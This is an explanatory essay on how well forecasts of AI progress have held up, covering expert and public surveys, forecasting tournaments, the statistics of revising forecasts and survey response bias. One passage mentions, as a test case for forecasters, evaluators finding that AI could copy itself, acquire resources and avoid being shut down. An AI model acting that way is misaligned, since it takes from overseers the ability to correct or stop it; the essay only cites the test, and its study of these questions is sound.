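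On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record exceeded the public's forecast within three weeks of the survey's opening. The experts' forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months. It isn't wrong yet, but a 10% improvement by December would exceed it. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implied a doubling about every four months, and he considers it on track.

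Other forecasts were about AI use and revenue rather than benchmarks. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high.

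Todd had argued publicly that AGI could arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in concluding that other people underestimated progress. But he also reports his own errors. By his count, three of the LEAP results he forecast fell within his ranges, and he underestimated progress on the two he missed.

His claim that superforecasters underestimated AI the most doesn't hold for every question. They expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists their median date for AI to beat human superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy, as 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

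AI came close to that milestone well before any of those dates. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

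Good Judgment disputes what the ForecastBench result means. The human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on adjustments for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, which the comparison doesn't reflect. These are reasonable objections to calling AI a better forecaster than people, but they matter less for judging LEAP's forecasts. The panelists were predicting when AI would beat this particular baseline, and several mentioned the same weaknesses in explaining their dates. AI has matched the baseline but not yet beaten it, so the question remains open, but the panel's median of 2033 already looks too late.

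### The survey's unscored milestones

AI Impacts has the largest collection of dated AI milestones, but nobody seems to have scored it systematically. Korzekwa and co-authors report in the journal version of the 2023 survey that respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. These include building a payment site and fine-tuning a language model (giving an existing model extra training for a particular purpose).

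AI can probably do some of this already. One of the tasks in RE-Bench is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, and in 2025 the best system's average score on the benchmark passed the level of human experts. But that average covered only five of the seven tasks, and someone would still have to check AI's abilities against the survey's definition of each milestone.

Suppose the median forecast for one of these milestones was exactly five years in October 2023, and its probability followed the same curve as in the forecasts of the invented respondents Clara and David. The milestone would then have had a 27% chance of arriving within three years. If AI had reached three out of ten such milestones by October 2026, the forecasts would look well calibrated. If it had reached eight, they would look much too slow.

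According to Todd, the median respondent in the 2024 round expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Checking the proof could take years, but if it is correct, AI reached the milestone about 28 years earlier than the median respondent expected.

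Other forecasters hadn't expected it so soon either. Early LEAP forecasts published by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance for a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. One surprise is weak evidence that Todd and the survey respondents were poorly calibrated, but the evidence is stronger because other forecasts about mathematics erred in the same direction. However, nobody has published an equally prominent account of the survey milestones that are running late.

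### Where forecasts were slow and where they weren't

Several of the worst underestimates were for benchmarks on which AI was scoring very low. AI scored 6.9% on MATH when Hypermind's forecasters started, and the leading models had solved one in fifteen of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. Todd suggests that errors like these happen because a rise from 2% to 4% may reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20% but looks tiny on a chart.

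On this invented benchmark, the odds of solving a problem double every year. The last column extends the first year's gain in a straight line.

| Year | Score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 19% |
| 5 | 63% | 28% |
| 7 | 87% | 37% |

The straight line is badly wrong by the fifth year, although the rate of progress has not changed. Extending a straight line can also produce forecasts that are too high near the top of the scale. The score rises by 14 points between years 5 and 6, and someone who expected it to keep rising that fast would forecast more than 100% for year 8. This may be part of what happened on SWE-bench Verified, where some respondents argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve.

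Forecasts were wrong about revenue as well as benchmarks. Revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected, including people who thought HLMI was only a few years away. Forecasts of effects that depend on the rest of society were either more accurate or too high. Public concern barely changed, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

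Some published forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence in about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

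The record contains fewer independent tests than questions. AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that this would continue. Todd says he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so most cautious forecasts for 2025 and 2026 failed together. If progress had slowed, the same forecasts would have done better, even though the forecasters were no more skilled.

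The choice of questions probably exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate AI progress in general. Question writers tend to pick benchmarks on which current systems do poorly but progress seems possible, and developers then work to raise the scores. Record scores also can't fall, so a good or lucky result raises them but a bad one has no effect. Far fewer resolved questions cover abilities that developers aren't trying to improve. The robustness benchmark in Steinhardt's contest may be the nearest example, and it was the only one of the four on which progress was slower than forecast.

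For decisions about the next year or two, these results are a good reason to distrust a forecast that assumes AI benchmarks will barely improve. They are a weaker reason to move every HLMI date earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

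## How forecasts change when people revise them

Many people who answered the question about Bostrom in 2022 would probably give a different number today. Published timelines have also moved, some by more than a decade. Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 yet, but we can check whether it changes from year to year as a careful forecaster's would.

### Today's forecast and tomorrow's

Someone who expects to raise her forecast next month should raise it now. More exactly, her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next month, each weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold it.

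Suppose a forecaster, Nora, gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and a company is about to release a new model. She sees a 30% chance that the model will impress her, which would raise her forecast to 61%, and a 70% chance that it will disappoint her, which would lower it to 31%. The average is 0.3 × 61% + 0.7 × 31% = 40%, which matches her current forecast, so she is consistent. If she would move to 70% or 40% instead, the average would be 49%, and she should forecast 49% today.

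A forecaster can follow this rule and still predict the direction of a change, though people often assume otherwise. Nora knows that her forecast will probably fall, but the average change can still be zero because the likely fall is small and the unlikely rise is large. Her forecast could drop slightly for many months in a row without any mistake on her part.

Similarly, a forecaster who is already fairly confident, say at 80%, should expect most of the remaining evidence to raise her estimate in small steps, with an occasional large fall. So a run of small changes in one direction is only weak evidence that a forecaster reacts too slowly.

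### Why median dates drift

The rule holds for probabilities but not for median dates. Suppose a milestone has a 6.7% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived, which puts the median ten years away. If a year passes without it, the median is still ten years away, so the median date is now a year later. The probability of arrival by the original median date, now nine years away, has fallen from 50% to 46%.

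The forecaster had already allowed for this. At the start, she saw a 6.7% chance that the milestone would arrive within the year, which would take her probability to 100%, and a 93.3% chance that it wouldn't, which would take it to 46.4%. The weighted average is 50%. But she could predict with 93% confidence that her median would move a year later, and she could consistently forecast "ten years away" every year for decades.

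How fast the median drifts depends on the shape of the forecast. Clara, the respondent whose median was 15 years, thinks that HLMI is unlikely at first and becomes more likely later, so a few quiet years barely affect her. Oskar, another invented forecaster, is unsure whether current methods can produce HLMI at all. He gives a 50% chance that they can, in which case he sees a 20% chance of success each year, and a 50% chance that they can't, in which case he sees only 1% a year. This is what happens to each forecast if three years pass without HLMI and without any other news:

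| Forecast | Median at the start | Median after three quiet years | Probability of arrival by the original median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara (yearly chance rises) | Year 15.1 | Year 15.8 | 48% |
| Constant yearly chance | Year 10 | Year 13 | 38% |
| Oskar (methods work soon or hardly at all) | Year 10.4 | Year 30 | 33% |

Oskar's median shifts later by almost twenty years because each quiet year makes him more doubtful of current methods. His probability of arrival by the original date has fallen by 17 points, which is a real change but much less dramatic than the shift in the median, which a newspaper would report as Oskar abandoning his short timelines. Asking for the probability of arrival by a fixed year, as well as the median, therefore makes it easier to follow a forecaster's opinion over time.

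### Measuring excess movement

We usually can't tell whether a particular revision was right, because we don't know what the evidence justified. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows how to test a series of revisions without knowing this, by comparing how much the forecast moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes.

They measure the uncertainty in a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. If a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

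(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

For a rational forecaster, *p* − *q* is zero on average, so movement must equal the fall in uncertainty on average. People show too much movement if they keep changing their minds without becoming more certain, and too little if they become certain without moving much.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. It starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

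| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

Half of cases have a movement of 0.3125 and half have 0.0625, so the average is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty. A person who went from 25% to 50% and then to 0% moved more than average without doing anything wrong. One series of forecasts is rarely enough to prove that a forecaster is irrational. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin believe that movement above about 1.31 would be suspicious at the usual 5% level, although the limit they can prove is higher. A forecast that kept swinging by 20 points would need 33 swings to reach 1.31.

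The test works much better on many forecasts together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 forecasters in the IARPA tournament and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The same people tended to move too much in both halves of a year, so the habit seems to last. Prices on the sports betting exchange Betfair moved by close to the justified amount once they had removed very short-term fluctuations from the data.

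Forecasts can move too much even when people don't overreact to important news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI closely could make both mistakes, by changing her forecast too much after every minor product launch and too little after a result like Minerva's.

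The test doesn't work on a series of dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that when people report only their average estimate of a quantity, any sequence of changes could be rational under some set of beliefs. Probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, which gives a scale for judging changes, but a forecast date could be next year or a thousand years away, so the test would also need the forecast's spread. A median that moves from 2040 to 2030 and back to 2035 may look erratic, but nobody can tell from the dates alone whether it is.

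### Small steps and accurate forecasters

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) asked whether the way people revise their forecasts can identify good forecasters. They studied 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone on up to 481 geopolitical questions. They measured people's revision habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so that the two measures didn't come from the same forecasts.

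Typical forecasters made only an initial forecast and one revision per question, and changed their probability by about 20 percentage points. Atanasov and colleagues grouped forecasters by whether they revised more or less often than the median person, and by whether they changed their probabilities by more or less than 19 points.

| Revisions | Brier score (0 to 2) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
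|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

The Brier score here, 0.583, is the sum of a term for the difficulty of the questions and the calibration error, minus the discrimination. People who made small, frequent revisions did better almost entirely because of discrimination, meaning they were better at telling which events would happen.

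The frequency and size of revisions seem to matter for different reasons. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but ended up much more accurate. They also clicked on more news links. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the first forecast, so they had less to correct. Entering the same number again was associated with slightly worse accuracy, even though it takes some effort.

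Forecasters could become less accurate if they forced themselves to make smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the final Brier scores became up to 4% worse. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%. Most people had reacted slightly too little by their last forecast, yet the same data showed too much movement on Augenblick and Rabin's test. Both findings can hold if people's forecasts move back and forth before ending at one that is still too cautious.

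Some experimental evidence suggests that better habits improve accuracy. The project gave about half of its forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training that included how to start from the frequency of similar past events. Trained forecasters made 12% smaller revisions, and the researchers attribute 29% (range 9% to 55%) of the training's effect on accuracy to these smaller revisions.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to subjects where large shifts are more common. Their questions were usually open for about three months and often concerned gradual political change. AI forecasters have to deal with events such as the jump in scores on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50%, after which a small revision would have been a mistake.

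### Four rounds of researchers

The longest series of AI timeline forecasts is the 50% date for HLMI from AI Impacts' four surveys. To separate drift from other changes, the last column below gives the dates we would expect if the previous round's respondents had learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived. The earlier year assumes that the yearly chance they give HLMI of arriving rises as Clara's does, and the later year assumes that it stays constant.

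| Round | Date for HLMI | Date from drift alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2062 to 2067 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2060 to 2061 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2047 to 2048 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round. This is probably a matter of rounding, since Grace and colleagues give the date as 2060 but also describe it as 37 years away.)

The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but a date that stays the same as time passes is in effect a more optimistic forecast of progress. By this rough measure, the 2022 respondents expected HLMI two to seven years sooner than they would have from drift alone.

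Drift can't explain the 13-year move in the other direction between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and chance is unlikely to explain it either. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities and found it significant for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.005). ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI came out between the two rounds. Researchers may have learned something about AI, or they may have been influenced by what people around them were saying.

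Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 got an earlier date and 11 a later one, and on average the date moved one year earlier. Some tasks were already expected within a few years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the HLMI forecast fell by a large proportion, from about 37 years away to 24, which suggests that researchers changed their minds about the whole field by more than their answers on particular tasks can explain.

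Comparisons with 2016 are harder to interpret. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had already asked about then, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds. Part of this shift was unavoidable because the survey asks how many years from now a task will become possible. If respondents in 2016 expected a task by 2020, respondents in 2022 couldn't give an equally early date, even if AI had already done it. The forecast for FAOL also moved more than 25 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the forecast for HLMI barely changed. Anyone who treats one of these series as a record of what researchers learned has to explain why the other moved differently.

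Researchers gave the 2042 date in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026, so it leaves out almost two years of news. Different people also answered each round. The 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two, although respondents from the original two had similar views to the rest. Comparing rounds can therefore show that opinion in the field has changed, but not that any individual researcher has changed her mind.

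### The same 49 people, three years later

To see how individuals revise their forecasts, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, wrote in 2019 to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable forecasts from the earlier round. As far as they knew, nobody had previously asked the same people twice for forecasts of AI progress.

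The 49 people's combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. If they thought HLMI had a constant chance of arriving each year, the passage of time alone would explain at most about three of those 14 years. But the change wasn't statistically significant, because 49 people who disagree widely can produce a difference of that size by chance. The result is weak evidence that researchers had come to expect HLMI later, and stronger evidence that they hadn't come to expect it much sooner.

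Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers, whose forecast date was 2060. They compared this with 2058 for the full 2016 sample and described opinion as stable. However, the 2016 sample had answered a question about HLMI, while the new respondents answered one about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

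The 2019 milestone looks easier, so researchers whose opinions hadn't changed should have given it an earlier date. They gave almost the same date, perhaps because they had become more pessimistic, as the 49 people may have. Or respondents may not pay much attention to the difference between "every task" and "more than 90% of all tasks".

The method of combining answers had also changed. The 2016 survey's published date was 2061, but Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same answers by taking the median of the curves' parameters. A difference of two or three years between surveys is therefore no larger than the effect of changing the method.

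Distant and near forecasts also moved differently. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, while respondents in 2019 expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change. If so, that progress led researchers to expect the novel sooner but barely changed when they expected HLMI.

### Metaculus, the AI Futures Project and LEAP

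Metaculus forecasters can revise at any time, so their dates should react to news faster than a survey's. Their median date for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. By July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032. The move from 2039 to 2031 must reflect news or a change in who was forecasting, since drift would have made the date later. The more recent change could be drift alone, because with a constant yearly chance, a mid-2025 median of 2031 would become 2032 a year later if forecasters learned only that general AI hadn't arrived yet.

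It would be odd if the forecasters had learned nothing, because AI improved quickly that year. They may have expected about that much progress, or the news may have mattered less to their forecasts because it concerned software, while the Metaculus question also requires a system to assemble a model car. These explanations have different implications for HLMI, and a median date isn't enough to tell them apart.

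Forecasts can also seem to change when no forecaster has revised them, because the definitions differ. Metaculus retitled its 2020 question on artificial general intelligence to refer to "weakly general AI", so someone who compares an old headline about that question with a current one about "general AI" is comparing forecasts of different milestones.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts in public. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and so improve faster and faster.) The words "after all" reflect a change of direction, since the group's earlier grading of its scenario was a reason to move dates later.

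Remeasuring past progress can by itself move such dates by months. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives three years after April 2025. The group first estimated that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch the three years to 4.6 and put superintelligence in late 2029. When it graded the same progress again, it revised the estimate to 75%, which would stretch the three years to four and put superintelligence in the spring of 2029, about half a year earlier.

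These forecasters' dates may well keep moving in both directions. People who think, as Oskar does, that current methods will either work soon or stall should change their medians a lot as they learn which is true, so the reversal isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. But the same forecasters might give a different date in three months, which matters to anyone planning around one.

LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it is better suited than AI Impacts' survey to showing whether individuals change their minds. One of its questions is about METR's record for the longest software tasks. In May 2026, a result of 3.1 hours almost reached the 3.4 hours that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had forecast for December.

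A panelist asked again in June could leave her forecast just above 3.1 hours if she thought that result was progress she had expected later in the year. If she thought it had raised the starting point and that growth would continue at the rate she had assumed, doubling every seven months, her new forecast for December should be 6.7 hours. Panelists who saw the same news could honestly give either answer. Asking them for their expected rate of growth as well would show which view they took.

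LEAP's 23% for rapid progress also changed, but only because the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description. Comparing the original figure with a later probability therefore wouldn't show a change of opinion.

### Does discussion bring people together?

People can also change their forecasts because someone persuades them, and participants in the XPT tried to persuade each other. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's median forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Although each group had read the other's arguments, the experts' median was still about eight times as high.

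In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller project in which 22 participants, one group worried about AI and the other skeptical, worked together to find out why they disagreed. Neither group moved much towards the other. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

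They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Here is an invented example of why even good evidence may do so little. Petra gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and Quinn gives it 1%. They agree that a test has a 60% chance of an alarming result if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

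| | Petra | Quinn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| After an alarming result | 43% | 3% | 40 points |
| After a reassuring result | 11% | 0.5% | 11 points |

Under the rule for rational revision, Petra and Quinn each expect their own forecast to stay the same on average and the other's to move closer. Petra expects Quinn's to rise to 1.2% on average, and Quinn expects Petra's to fall to 17.6%. An alarming result would double the gap between them in percentage points, even though they agree completely about how to read the test. People who start with very different beliefs can therefore share evidence, reason well and still end up further apart, at least for a time.

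Some of the disagreement in the 2024 project was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being, the skeptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group gave 40%. A skeptic who thinks powerful AI is far away can give a tiny probability for this century and still take the danger seriously.

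Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used another form of discussion, the Delphi method. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They gave their reasons, saw other people's answers and could then change their own. The experts were anonymous to one another, which makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others by reputation.

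One purpose of the rounds was to remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions. That would be useful for HLMI and FAOL, where the wording seems to matter so much. But discussion can't always fix a flawed question. The study's harm scale was designed for harm to people, and experts found it hard to apply to harm suffered by AI systems. Several said their ratings on that item reflected doubts about the question more than a judgment of the risk.

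### Agreement and accuracy

After three rounds, the experts gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. Catastrophes included events with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% reflects uncertainty about the panel's average opinion. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies.

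Even when outcomes are known, forecasters' average score can improve simply because they moved toward agreement, without anyone learning more about the event. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 80% and 20%, then talk and both settle on 50%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.04 and 0.64 before the discussion, an average of 0.34, and are both 0.25 afterwards. The averages are the same if it doesn't happen. The average score therefore improves whatever the outcome, although the average forecast is still 50% and neither person has learned anything about the event.

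Researchers should compare the accuracy of a group's combined forecast before and after a discussion. If one person says 80% and persuades another who gave a lower number, their combined forecast rises to 80%. They would agree equally closely whether the persuader knew more or was merely the better talker, but over many such questions the combined forecast would score better in the first case and worse in the second. The Good Judgment Project found that teamwork improved accuracy, but its forecasters received scores within months and could learn whose arguments to trust.

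Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, and their five-year period ends in late 2030. Someone could then check whether any changes the experts made to their ratings between rounds brought the ratings closer to what happened. This would be a small test because the 24 risks overlap.

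## Who answers, and how that biases the results

Discussion can only change the forecasts of people who take part, and most people invited to a survey never reply. A survey can therefore misrepresent opinion in a field even if every respondent is honest and careful.

People can be left out of the sample at four stages. They have to enter AI research or follow it closely, be invited by an organizer, reply, and, in a panel or on a platform, keep participating.

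| Stage | ESPAI | LEAP experts | A prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the field | People who chose to do AI research | AI researchers, economists and policy staff | People interested in both AI and betting |
| Getting an invitation | Recent authors at six publication venues | Experts whom officials might consult | Anyone who may legally trade |
| Replying | 15% in 2023 | About 7% | People who disagree with the price |
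| Staying | Each round stands alone | Completions fell by about a quarter over three waves | Traders who still have money and interest |

### How non-response biases an average

Suppose 10% of researchers answer a survey and give HLMI an average chance of 50% by some year, while the other 90% would have said 40%. The average for the whole field is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40% = 41%, so the survey's figure is nine points too high. In general,

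bias = non-response rate × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

which here is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. The number of replies doesn't appear in the formula. The 2023 date for HLMI came from 1,714 people. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of sampling error would be about 1.4 points, but the nine-point bias would be just as large with a million replies.

A higher response rate can make the bias worse. Suppose the organizers double the response to 20% with a reminder that attracts only enthusiasts, who say 70%. The respondents' average rises from 50% to 60%, while the average for the whole field is still 41%, so the error grows from 9 points to 19. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if people's reasons for replying are unrelated to their forecasts.

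### Who enters the field and who gets an invitation

People who think human-level AI is impossible have less reason to spend a career on AI, which would make researchers' forecasts earlier than those of equally informed outsiders. Some people who expect it soon may leave research for policy work because they are worried, which would make the remaining researchers' forecasts later. A survey of current researchers can't measure either effect because it leaves out people who never entered the field or have left it.

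Experts may expect faster AI progress than the public because they know more about AI, or because people who expect fast progress are more likely to become experts. Comparing the two groups' forecasts doesn't separate these explanations. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score had passed both figures by September 2026, so the experts' forecast was closer, but they could have been better informed or just more optimistic.

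The effect of the invitation list is easier to see. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. (They also called this HLMI, but it is an easier milestone than ESPAI's.)

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
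| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 |

Attendees of the AGI conferences gave a date eight to ten years earlier than the other groups did. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median, 2040, was also the median for all respondents. Averaging the four groups' medians, which weights each group equally, gives 2047. The published figure therefore depends partly on which conferences took place that winter in Oxford, where Müller and Bostrom worked.

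The means don't show the same pattern. They were 2073 for the AGI attendees and 2072 for the most-cited authors, but a few very distant years can shift a mean a lot. Both kinds of average also leave out people who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date, so the published 90% median of 2075 covers only the other 142. Counting the 28 as later than everyone else would make that median later.

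Older conference polls differ even more. At a 2006 meeting to mark fifty years of AI research, attendees estimated the earliest that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and 41% were "never". Three years later, 21 attendees of an AGI conference gave 2045 as the year by which AI had a 50% chance of doing Nobel-level research. Müller and Bostrom report both results. The questions differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

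ESPAI's invitation list is more neutral because it includes everyone with a findable address who recently published at one of six leading venues. The list could still miss researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, since they have less to publish if their company keeps its best work secret.

Their absence can matter more for forecasting than for measuring opinion. Suppose they make up 5% of the field and give HLMI a 60% chance by 2035, while everyone else says 30%. Leaving them out would lower the average from 31.5% to 30%, a trivial error in a measure of opinion. But if they give 60% because they have seen unreleased models, a forecaster would miss evidence that could justify a change of much more than 1.5 points. They may also give 60% because they own shares in these companies, or because people who expect fast progress seek jobs there.

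### Who replied to ESPAI

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 didn't work. The remaining 18,459 produced 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. In 2024, AI Impacts received 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses, or about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them, or 8%. (If we count the addresses that didn't work, the 2023 rate was 14%.)

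Such rates are normal for large surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4% response rate. But a normal rate can still leave a large bias if the people who don't respond hold different views from those who do.

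AI Impacts tries to give people reasons to reply that are unrelated to their opinions. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients got an announcement, an invitation and at least four reminders, and could earn $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for about 16 minutes' work. Grace and colleagues first tested the payment on two random groups, each 5% of the addresses, and offered it to only one. That group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. Reminders also seem to help. According to AI Impacts, 8% to 9% of recipients replied at first in 2022, and the rate reached about 17% after several reminders.

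In other expert studies, people's reasons for taking part are harder to separate from their opinions. Many of the 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also co-authored the paper, and co-authoring a paper on AI risks probably appeals more to people who think those risks are important.

To see who was missing in 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women replied at about 66% of the base rate (the rate for everyone invited), people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84%. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. (The paper applies the 84% to people in Asia, while AI Impacts applies it to people who studied there. The paper also compares women with non-respondents instead of with everyone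 invited, which makes little difference.)

People who had studied in Asia were underrepresented, which probably made the HLMI date slightly too late. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, and they made up 624 of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison (38.8%). If they replied at 84% of the base rate, they were about 46.2% of everyone invited. Correcting for the missing 7.4 percentage points would make the average date about ten months earlier (0.074 × 11 years).

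That correction assumes that people from Asia who didn't reply think like those who did. The low response from industry is harder to interpret, because "industry" includes both frontier AI companies and firms that use AI to detect credit card fraud. Grace and colleagues found that most of the traits they checked had no significant association with HLMI forecasts. But their comparisons by citations and by time in the field used groups of only 36 to 65 people. With answers this varied, a ten-point difference between two groups that small could easily go unnoticed.

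### What the checks establish for timelines

AI Impacts wrote its main defense to answer critics who suspected that people worried about extinction had taken the survey in large numbers and inflated its risk estimates. Only some of its arguments apply equally well to timelines.

The vague invitation protects against response bias less well for the timeline questions than for the extinction questions. It didn't mention extinction, so few people could have replied or refused because of their views on that. But it did mention the future of AI progress, the subject of the timeline questions, and someone who thinks forecasting AI is a waste of time could have deleted the email because of that phrase.

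The low drop-out rate is also good evidence that few people left after seeing a timeline question. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most skipped question, about when AI researchers' own jobs could be automated, got answers from 90%. But these figures cover only people who had already decided to take part.

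AI Impacts' strongest check compares respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about them gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, the same as everyone else. The median therefore doesn't depend on people strongly motivated by AI risk.

This doesn't show whether interested people give earlier dates for HLMI. AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published the same comparison for timelines, although the survey included a question about how much people had thought about when HLMI would arrive, and anyone can download the anonymized answers. The median is also a blunt measure, because so many people choose the round number 5% that the median could stay there even if other answers changed.

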